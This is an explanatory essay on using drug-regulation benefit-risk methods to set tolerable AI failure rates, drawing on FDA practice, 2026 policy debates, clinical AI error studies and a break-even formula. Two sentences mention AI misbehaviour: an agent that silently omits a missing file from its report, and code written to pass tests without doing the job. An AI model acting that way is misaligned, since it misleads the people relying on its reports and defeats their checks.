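# Using Drug-Style Benefit-Risk Assessment to Set Acceptable AI Failure Rates

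## How drug regulators weigh benefit and harm, and why some want AI judged the same way

Drug regulators use benefit-risk assessment to decide whether a medicine should go on sale. They judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use, given the uncertainties and the alternatives. Any drug can harm some of the people who take it, so requiring drugs to be harmless would rule out all of them.

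Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. Developers can make an AI system's mistakes rarer but have not found a way to eliminate them, so anyone who uses such a system accepts some number of mistakes. Since at least 2017, lawyers, researchers and politicians have looked to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a way to decide how many are too many, usually under the slogan "an FDA for AI". The FDA decides whether new medicines may be sold in the United States.

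An AI model is a trained system whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that encode what it has learned. A general-purpose model, which much of the policy literature calls a "foundation model", can be put to many uses that its developer did not individually specify. OpenAI's GPT-4 was an early example. An application is a product built on a model for a particular use, such as a tool that summarizes medical consultations. A failure is an output or action that is wrong or unwanted for that use, whether or not it does harm. If the summarizing tool records the wrong dose and the doctor corrects it, the tool has still failed. The failure rate is the number of failures per stated unit of use, such as three wrong summaries per hundred consultations. The tolerable failure rate is the highest rate at which the use is still worth allowing.

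### What "safe" means for a drug

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may market a new drug only after the FDA finds it safe and effective for the conditions of use described on its label. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a nonbinding FDA guidance document, explains both requirements. Effectiveness requires substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its maker claims, and safety requires a showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

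In this sense, a drug is safe or unsafe only for a particular use, so the same drug can be safe for one group of patients and unsafe for another. A drug with no benefit cannot be safe, even if its side effects are mild, because it has no benefit to outweigh them.

The FDA makes this judgment for the intended population as a whole, so it may reject a drug that some patients would take knowing the risks. This can happen, for instance, when the benefit is modest or varies widely between patients and nobody can predict who will suffer a serious, irreversible harm. If the company can identify the patients who gain most or risk least, the FDA may still approve the drug with a label that covers only them.

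### The framework, row by row

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for these judgments without changing the criteria for approval. The resulting framework is a table that FDA reviewers fill in for each new drug, with four rows, two columns, and an overall conclusion at the bottom.

The first row, "Analysis of Condition", describes the disease: how common it is, how it progresses, whether it is fatal, and how it affects patients' daily lives. In the second row, "Current Treatment Options", reviewers record the treatments patients can already get, including drugs prescribed outside their approved uses and non-drug treatments, and note which patients do not respond to them or cannot tolerate them. Neither row covers the new drug itself, and the FDA calls their content the therapeutic context.

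For the "Benefit" row, reviewers ask how well the company designed its trials and whether the trials measured something that matters to patients. They ask how large the effect is, with what margin of error, and how long it lasts. They also look at how the effect varies among patients, since a modest average can hide the fact that a few patients live much longer. Finally, they ask whether the result will hold for people the trials barely included, such as older patients with several illnesses.

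The "Risk and Risk Management" row covers how severe and likely each harm is, whether it is reversible, and how certain it is that the drug causes it. Reviewers consider whether doctors can predict, monitor for or prevent the harm. They also consider how ordinary practice will differ from a trial, where staff watch patients more closely. For some drugs, the row includes harm to people who are not patients. With opioid painkillers, for example, the agency counts misuse and accidental exposure among others who may get hold of them. Reviewers also judge whether measures to reduce risk, from label warnings to special safety programs, are likely to work.

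In every row, reviewers use the "Evidence and Uncertainties" column to record what they know and how well they know it, and the "Conclusions and Reasons" column to record what they conclude from it. This lets later readers distinguish the data from the reviewers' judgment. The split applies even to the first two rows, because the agency may know little about how a disease progresses without treatment.

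The conclusion then weighs the third and fourth rows in light of the first two. Timing can matter, for example when harms come within weeks and benefits take years. The patient's ability to notice that a drug is not helping and stop taking it can also matter, since that limits exposure to the risk.

The framework is qualitative, with no formula or numerical threshold. Two reviewers could fill in the left-hand column identically and still disagree. Anyone who wants to use the framework to set a tolerable failure rate for AI will have to add their own method of calculating it.

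### Why there is no single acceptable rate of side effects

Consider two imaginary drugs, each of which kills 1 in every 100 people who take it.

The first drug treats an aggressive cancer. Of 100 patients, 60 would die within a year without treatment. With the drug, 40 die of the cancer and 1 dies of the drug, so it prevents 19 deaths on balance. The second drug is a preventive medicine for healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 20 would die of the disease without the drug. The drug prevents 10 of those deaths but causes 100 others.

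The side-effect rate is the same in both cases. The cancer drug would save more people than it killed as long as it killed fewer than 20 in 100. For the preventive medicine, the limit is 10 in 10,000, which is 200 times lower. A regulator would want to stay well below both limits, if only because the estimates of benefit and harm are uncertain.

The limit also depends on the available alternatives. Suppose a rival cancer drug also cuts cancer deaths to 40 but kills only 1 patient in 1,000. The first drug now has little to offer a patient who could take either, although nothing about it has changed. The FDA says it may accept greater risk where no treatment exists, and is likely to tolerate less where many less risky options exist or where the users may be healthy people.

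The amount of uncertainty the agency accepts also depends on the therapeutic context. It may approve a drug on less certain evidence if the disease is serious and has few or no treatments, and it may accept smaller trials for rare diseases. It still requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

### From trials to monitoring

A company tests a new compound on animals first, and then on people in phases. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and efficacy in patients. The company submits the results in a very large dossier, which the FDA uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency often orders further trials, collects reports of adverse events (harmful occurrences during use, whether or not the drug caused them), and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

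### Two ideas inside "an FDA for AI"

That process contains two things which the slogan runs together. One is a power and the other is a way of judging.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. The definition requires both the tests and the decision, so President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI falls outside it. The order required developers of certain models to report test results to the government but gave no official a veto.

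The way of judging is benefit-risk assessment, which concerns how much failure is tolerable and is silent on who gets to refuse.

Regulatory approval and the weighing of benefit against risk can each exist without the other. A government could license AI models and refuse any model above some level of capability without asking what good it would do. A hospital choosing a tool to summarize consultations can work through the FDA's four rows with no regulator involved. Medicine already has something like this second case. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that doctors and insurers can decline to recommend or pay for an approved drug they think unhelpful, and describes them as a second line of defense.

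For the hospital, the rows might look like this:

| Row of the framework | For a drug | For a tool that summarizes medical consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How bad is the disease, and for whom? | What does note-taking now cost doctors and patients? |
| Current treatment options | What else can patients get, and how well does it work? | How accurate are the notes that doctors write themselves? |
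| Benefit | How much does the drug improve outcomes that matter to patients? | How much time does the tool save, and does care improve? |
| Risk and risk management | Which harms occur, how often, and can doctors prevent them? | Which errors occur, how often, and does the doctor catch them? |

An organization that uses the regulators' method without their legal power can still fill in the table, but it will have less evidence to put in it. Companies run expensive drug trials largely because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, which gives the firm a reason to test more. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski for the stronger historical claim that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency existed to make companies find out. A hospital with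 no regulator behind it has only the figures the vendor chose to publish and the results of any tests the hospital can afford to run.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the veto power itself would transfer easily to the most advanced AI models. They argue that drug approval depends on conditions that people take for granted. Regulators have a definite thing to regulate, the molecule, and they know which firms are developing drugs and can see when those firms run tests. A company would struggle to sell an unapproved drug in secret, partly because insurers would not pay for it. Most of these conditions matter for enforcing a veto, but a hospital can fill in the benefit-risk table without them.

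The harms must also be measurable, a condition on their list that matters just as much for the weighing. With drugs, regulators mostly know where to look (liver damage is the standard example), and the harms occur often enough in trials for ordinary statistics to work. Carpenter and Ezell see deep ambiguity about what the harms of frontier AI are. The problem is smaller for a single application, where fewer things can go wrong. The AI Now Institute similarly found that FDA methods carry over most directly to applications and may be unworkable for the underlying models.

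### Who has proposed it

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt made an early case for regulating algorithms like drugs. Tutt compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs and expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those that had shaped the FDA.

The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when two witnesses at the same Senate hearing proposed different versions of it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked for an FDA-like regime that could block large-scale deployment after "balancing risks and benefit". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, but his proposal did not include weighing benefits.

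Two policy institutes then studied the comparison and reached different conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop, drew on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. It recommended that regulators approve foundation models before they reach the market, and that high-risk applications go through a second, separate approval. It also conceded that the FDA assesses products in narrow contexts and might miss the wider risks of a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute called "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It also argued that AI policy had concentrated on harms while hardly anyone had asked developers to show the benefits of their systems, and without that evidence a regulator has nothing to weigh the harms against.

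In an essay quoted by the AI Now Institute, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued that proposals to require approval before AI is released would lead to "technological stagnation". Critics of drug approval similarly argue that delay itself causes deaths.

The White House took up the slogan in 2026 and dropped it within a month. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). No drug has ever had to be "proven safe" in the everyday sense of the phrase. Concern about cybersecurity, and in particular about Anthropic's Mythos model, prompted the idea. The industry was split. The Miami Herald relayed reports that OpenAI favored the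 idea and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had reservations.

The order that President Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead sets up a voluntary review. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", and it invites developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes that clause as a late addition, while Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft already ruled out a mandate. Both describe the review as voluntary in the draft and the final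 order.

Just Security also makes the best case for a narrow veto. It argues that a regulator could test whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, since that is a fairly objective question, even while other harms remain hard to measure. It also argues that a voluntary scheme does nothing about a developer who declines to take part. This is a good argument, but a benchmark of this kind measures a hazard, and a regulator that relied on it alone would still have no standard for how much failure to allow in a useful product.

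On July 3 Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, told the *Financial Times*, "There will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) notes the awkward timing. Some weeks earlier, with no approval regime in place, the government had in effect refused release twice, by forcing Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and by pausing the launch of an OpenAI model.

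Congress took up the subject in September. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported talks on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe and let companies contest the decision in federal court. As described, the bill reverses the burden in drug law, which keeps a product off the market until the regulator approves it. Senator Jeff Merkley wanted a system closer to drug regulation: "You need the equivalent of FDA controlling new drugs" (quoted in Merison, 2026, *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety*). Senator Bernie Sanders and allies went further with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).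 The department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counts as "advanced". The bill was gaining support after the midterm elections, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, joined the call in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He argued that a drug company has to convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars, before it can sell anything, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement (the Chinese technology site IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

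Nearly all of the 2026 argument has been about the veto. The weighing of benefit against harm has had less attention, except at the FDA, which already regulates AI sold as a medical device. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The paper covers testing before a device reaches patients and monitoring afterwards in proportion to risk. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the paper proposes examining these devices somewhat as medical schools examine students and comparing them with average clinicians, so a device would not have to be free of error.

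According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the paper also sorts such software by risk along two axes. One is how severe the consequences of the software's output could be. The other is how independently the software acts, from supplying information to taking fully autonomous action. When it only supplies information, a clinician still has a chance to notice a mistake before it reaches the patient.

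## Errors, errors that are caught, and harm

Hospitals had to separate errors from harm long before AI, because people often make mistakes with medicines and most of those mistakes hurt nobody.

### Medication errors and adverse drug events

A medication error is a mistake made at any point from when a clinician decides to prescribe a drug to when the patient receives it. An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from a drug, whether or not anyone made a mistake. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on patient safety funded by the US government, explains the difference with heparin, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. If a doctor prescribes too much, the error does no harm if the pharmacist catches it, or if nobody notices and the patient is lucky enough to take the overdose without ill effects.

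PSNet classes a medication error as a "potential" adverse drug event whether someone caught it or it was harmless by luck. For AI, it is better to separate the two cases. A pharmacist who catches one overdose will probably catch the next, but an error that was harmless by luck may cause harm when a hospital starts using the same tool on sicker patients.

Errors and harms overlap little. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) followed 379 admissions to three units of a Boston hospital over 51 days. It found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders, and more than half of the errors involved a missing dose. It also found 25 adverse drug events, only 5 of which came from errors. So fewer than 1 error in 100 did harm, and eliminating every error would have prevented a fifth of the adverse drug events.

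In *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) tracked 4,031 admissions to two hospitals over six months. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made in ordering a drug, but none of those made in giving it to the patient. This is probably because a pharmacist and a nurse can catch a mistake in an order before the patient gets the drug, while nobody checks an injection after the nurse has given it.

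The detection share is the fraction of failures that someone or something catches before they do harm. In the same hospitals, it was about half at one end of this chain and zero at the other. An AI tool's place in the chain matters in the same way. If a draft note contains a wrong dose, the doctor can still catch it. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself, could order the drug directly, leaving one fewer person who might notice the error. Any calculation of a tolerable failure rate needs the detection share as well as the failure rate.

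### Failures per what?

The 530 medication errors at the Boston hospital amount to 5.3 per 100 orders, 0.3 per patient per day, or 1.4 per admission. "5 in 100" sounds more tolerable than "more than one for every patient admitted", although both describe the same errors.

AI developers have the same freedom to choose a unit. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had the language model GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations. They called a sentence in a note a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a major one if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Across 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences, they found 84 major hallucinations. Here is that one result in several units:

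| Unit | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Sentence of a note | 0.65% of sentences |
| Consultation | 19 per 100 notes; about 17% of notes contain at least one |
| Doctor's working day (25 consultations) | 4 or 5 a day |
| Patient with four consultations a year | about 53% of patients get at least one in a year |

The "at least one" figures assume errors occur at random across notes. If errors cluster in difficult consultations, fewer notes contain an error, but those that do contain more errors on average.

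The choice of unit matters even more for long tasks. If an agent makes an error at 1 step in 100 and never corrects itself, it will go wrong somewhere in about 40% of 50-step tasks. A rate per conversation also doesn't show how failures are spread across users. One failure per thousand conversations could mean one bad conversation each for many people or a long run of them for a few.

Units can also distort comparisons between kinds of error. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, there were 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions (relevant things the note left out) per note, so omissions were about nine times as common. The reported percentages, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, make the gap look much smaller because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer.

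A sensible default in benefit-risk assessment is to measure failures and benefits per the same unit of use, so that people can compare them. For example, a summarizing tool saves a doctor some minutes per consultation, so its errors should also be counted per consultation.

### Grading errors by severity

A rate per consultation still counts a misspelled street name and an invented prescription as one failure each. To address this, Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors and had two of them compare each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence. When the two disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

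The doctors found 191 hallucinations and graded 44% of them as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). The most common hallucinations were fabrications, at 43%. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted something clinically relevant from the consultation. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan, the part of the note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

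For errors that could affect care, the team then borrowed a risk grid from the rules for medical devices. It rates each error by how likely it is and by how severe the resulting harm could be, from a minor injury with quick recovery to the death of several patients. The severity scale carries over well to AI, but the likelihood scale needs care because its lowest class, "very low", covers anything that happens less than 1% of the time. A tool that writes 100,000 notes a day could make 900 life-threatening errors daily and stay in that class.

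The headline rates are also averages over 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, some of which nobody would sell. One failed attempt, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations from 25 notes. Of the best two versions, one made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and the other made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. These are small samples, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving. The model dates from 2023, so the error rates are more out of date than the method.

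Paying doctors to read every sentence is expensive, which is why some researchers look for automatic substitutes. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes scoring medical answers by the risk their wording carries. The score looks for phrases of several kinds, such as instructions to start or stop a treatment, statements that a patient must not take something, doses, advice about whether to seek urgent care, and names of high-risk drugs. Each phrase has a weight, set by hand, for how much damage it could do if a patient acted on it. The score is

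(sum of the weights of all risky phrases) ÷ (1 + log(1 + length of the answer)).

The division keeps long answers from scoring high just because they are long. A 50-word answer with one phrase of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores about 0.8, while a 200-word answer with the same phrases scores about 0.6.

Doshi ran 200 invented patient questions through three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models. The largest gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgency advice in 34%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle-sized model. The score shows which model gives such advice more often, which is useful to know before checking whether the advice is correct.

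The score cannot replace that check because, as Doshi acknowledges, it does not measure whether the advice is correct. A model that rightly sends a patient with chest pain to the emergency room scores worse than one that makes small talk. Some of the worst errors are also omissions. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a study in which radiation oncologists reviewed GPT-4's draft replies to patients. They judged that 7.1% of the drafts could endanger the patient if nobody edited them and 0.6% could kill, most often because the draft lacked an urgent instruction. A score that counts risky phrases would rate many of those drafts well.

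### How an average hides the dangerous errors

Grading errors by severity helps only if somebody looks at the severe ones separately. For example, a drug's indications are the conditions it treats, while its contraindications are the conditions in which a patient should not take it because the harm clearly outweighs any benefit. Confusing two indications may waste a prescription, but missing a contraindication can seriously injure someone.

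Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on indications and contraindications. They wrote 600 multiple-choice questions of each kind, with five options, so guessing would give 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications, but only from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications, which is not much better than guessing. The average rose from 27% to 38.5%, and nearly four-fifths of that improvement was on indications, where a mistake matters less. Somebody who saw only the average would overestimate how much safer the larger model was to ask about medicines.

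The likely cause is the text models learn from. Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles named 20% of a drug's indications but only 10% of its contraindications. The gap was even wider in abstracts of medical papers, while official FDA labels had no gap. When the researchers gave three models, including one from the Qwen2.5 family, a passage that named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14 points on contraindications and 11 on indications, so the models could use the safety facts when given them.

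A second, harder test let the models answer that they did not have enough information. These are the results on contraindications:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 64% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 13% | 20% | 67% |

OLMo is the most accurate of the three models and Granite the least, but a user of OLMo would get more than three times as many wrong answers as a user of Granite. When Granite declines to answer, the user at least knows that the question is still open, so the failure is already detected. All three are small models, and the best current ones surely know more contraindications. The size of their gap is unknown, and it can't be determined from an average score.

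### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

The evidence supports parts of the argument for setting stricter limits for AI than for other products. The argument is that AI errors look like correct answers and users rarely check them, so more errors go undetected and cause harm. This would be a serious argument if all of it were true, because a failure rate that seems acceptable can be intolerable when few of the errors are caught.

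Errors in text often look like correct answers. In the Mass General Brigham study, the oncologists mistook GPT-4's drafts for a human's 31% of the time, so style was not a reliable warning. But Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that some errors carry visible signs. In their study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians had to judge whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own.

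In 25 cases, the physician was right, the tool was wrong, and none of the tool's sources seemed to support its answer. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of them. When a source did seem to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the right one in only 8 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. The lack of support helped physicians recognize the error, while apparent support led them to abandon what they knew.

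Some errors do not show in an AI's output. Suppose an AI agent cannot find a file it needs, finishes the job without it and does not mention this in its report. The report contains no false statement, so a reader would catch the error only if they already knew the file was missing.

### Planted errors

The claim that users rarely check is harder to test, because checking happens in people's heads. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many go uncorrected. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. Only one doctor addressed all four.

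A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% in the other group, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably nearer 28 points. That average includes doctors who did not consult ChatGPT, since only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

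The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

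Those numbers can't be used to predict results in a hospital, because the system was fake, the experimenters had deliberately earned the radiologists' trust, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long. But rarer errors are not necessarily easier to catch, since a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in a thousand has little reason to keep looking for them.

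Job experience seems to help more than a course about AI, though no study here compares the two directly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, residents with more training were much less prone to the bias. Warnings also have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had heard that the AI might err said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the rest. Participants who noticed some errors may still have missed others.

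One remedy is to withhold AI predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians then left more patients without treatment they needed, apparently taking the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

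These experiments suggest that users' failure to check is only part of the problem, because users can also check a wrong answer and still accept it. Chanda's physicians had to inspect the sources for every answer, and they were still convinced to give up correct answers.

### From missed errors to harm

Missing many AI errors does not necessarily mean that more patients are harmed. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the tool was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and physicians still reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, a poor detection share of about a third. In 44 of the other 61 cases, the physician had already been wrong before seeing the tool's answer. The tool's errors therefore led physicians to change a right answer to a wrong one 17 times, while its correct answers led them to fix a wrong answer 110 times. In a few other cases, physicians switched to a wrong answer even though the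 tool was right. Overall, wrong answers fell from 29% to 17% of decisions.

Averages of this kind are little comfort to a patient whose doctor was right but switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's output. A critic could raise this as an objection, but it applies equally to any medicine that kills a few patients and saves more.

A low rate of harm from wrong AI advice may just mean that the tool is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, pathologists did harm by adopting wrong AI advice in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That total includes the great majority of observations, in which the advice was presumably right, so the figure does not show how well pathologists resist bad advice. The equivalent figure for Chanda's physicians is 17 in 736,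 or 2.3%, even though they caught only a third of the tool's errors. The share of errors caught is therefore useful alongside the harm rate. If an update makes the lung pathology tool worse, the pathologists may not catch the additional errors.

The last step of the argument also relies on the assumption that an uncaught error does damage. In the Boston hospital, more than 99% of medication errors did no damage. Some never reached the patient and others were harmless, but the study does not separate the two groups. Nobody has comparable figures for most uses of AI, and without them, knowing what share of errors is caught is little help in estimating how many people get hurt.

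### Drug harms can hide too

The argument that AI deserves special strictness also depends on a contrast with products whose harms are easy to see, and drugs are a poor example of such products. Millions of people took Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) after it went on sale in the United States in 1999. It caused heart attacks, but doctors could not see this from their own patients, because many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old and at risk of heart attacks anyway.

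The VIGOR trial gave an early warning in 2000. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The decisive evidence came from a trial meant to show that rofecoxib prevents growths in the colon. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that patients on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004, after five years on the market.

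By those figures, about half of the events among people taking rofecoxib would not have happened without it, but no doctor could have said which half. Individual AI errors are often easier to detect than individual drug harms. Anyone with a recording of the consultation can find an invented sentence in a note and say exactly what is wrong with it, although this takes time, which the tool was meant to save. The later consequences of an error are harder to trace. If a note leaves out a symptom and the patient's cancer is found six months late, the harm looks like ordinary bad luck, much as it did with rofecoxib.

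### Work that a machine can check

At the other extreme, some AI work can be checked almost completely. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, can write mathematical proofs. A small program verifies every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds or how tired the reader is. A model can fail 99 times in 100 at this and still be useful, because the failures waste only computing time. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

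Software tests give weaker protection because they catch mistakes only in behavior somebody thought to test, and a model can write code that passes the tests without doing the job. Still, a program with good tests is far easier to check than a summary of an unrecorded conversation.

The same general-purpose model can write the proof, the program and the summary. Its detection share may be close to 100% for the proof and close to zero for the summary, so no single figure is useful for the model, still less for AI as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, and that it affected pilots using automated systems long before language models. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer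 more to a machine as its output gets harder to verify.

A hospital that wants to know what share of AI errors its doctors catch will have to measure it in its own clinics. It could plant errors in a small sample of AI-written notes, count how many the doctors correct before signing, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. Doctors' complaints about the tool are no substitute, because doctors can complain only about the errors they notice.

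## Turning benefit and harm into a tolerable failure rate

A hospital that has measured its note-taking tool's failure rate and detection share still has to decide whether they are good enough. Doctors and drug companies make the same kind of decision about treatments, and they have several ways to quantify it.

### Counting patients helped and harmed

The simplest measure is the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to benefit. *Drug Efficacy and Safety* (Lynch, 2022) gives the example of a drug that cuts deaths from a disease from 10% to 5%. Of 100 patients, 90 would have lived anyway and 5 die despite the drug. The other 5 benefit, so the number needed to treat is 20. In general, the number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute fall in risk.

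The number needed to harm is the same calculation for a side effect. If the drug also raises the risk of bleeding from 0.1% to 1%, the absolute increase is 0.9 percentage points, so the drug causes bleeding in about 1 in 111 patients.

Lynch warns that the medical literature tends to report benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, because this makes the drug look better. For example, readers learn that a drug halves deaths and raises the risk of bleeding by only 0.9 percentage points, but not that it makes bleeding ten times as common.

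The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues provides both numbers for an AI tool. Over 736 decisions, the tool corrected 110 (about 1 in 7) and changed 17 from right to wrong (about 1 in 43).

These figures don't account for how serious each harm or benefit is. As Lynch points out, a drug that harms many more people than it helps may still be worth prescribing if the harms are mild and the benefit is survival. The dermatology tool improved about 6.5 decisions for each one it worsened. It therefore did more good than harm if the harm from a worsened decision was, on average, less than about 6.5 times the benefit from an improved one.

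### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, brought weights into the calculation in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). They considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Treating a patient who has it brings a benefit, B. Treating a patient who does not have it brings only a harm, C. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, so the doctor should treat when

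p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold for treatment is a 10% probability of disease. A doctor who treats patients at exactly that threshold treats nine healthy people for each sick one, so a 90% rate of needless treatment is tolerable with these weights. With a dangerous drug and a mild disease, even 5% might be too high.

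### A break-even failure rate

The same reasoning gives a tolerable failure rate for AI once it also accounts for the chance that someone catches the failure and the option of doing without the tool. The formula below is only an illustration, and no regulator uses it. All its benefits and harms are per unit of use, such as one consultation note.

- B is the value of a correct result.
- H is the cost of a failure that nobody catches.
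- c is the cost of a failure that somebody catches, such as the time it takes to correct.
- d is the detection share.
- V is the net value of the comparator, meaning whatever would happen without the tool. It already allows for the comparator's own failures.

If the failure rate is f, a fraction 1 − f of the results are correct and worth B each. Of the failures, a fraction 1 − d get through and cost H each, while a fraction d cost only c. The use is worth allowing if

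(1 − f)B − f[(1 − d)H + dc] ≥ V.

Collecting the terms in f gives B − f[B + (1 − d)H + dc] ≥ V, so the tolerable failure rate is

f* = (B − V) / (B + (1 − d)H + dc).

The numerator is how much a perfect tool would improve on the comparator. The denominator is the average loss from a failure, which includes both the benefit of the correct result the user did not get and the damage the failure caused. If V is as large as B, even a perfect tool is no improvement, so no failure rate is low enough.

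With no alternative (V = 0) and nobody checking (d = 0), the formula becomes f* = B / (B + H). The tool must then be right at least H / (B + H) of the time, which is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold.
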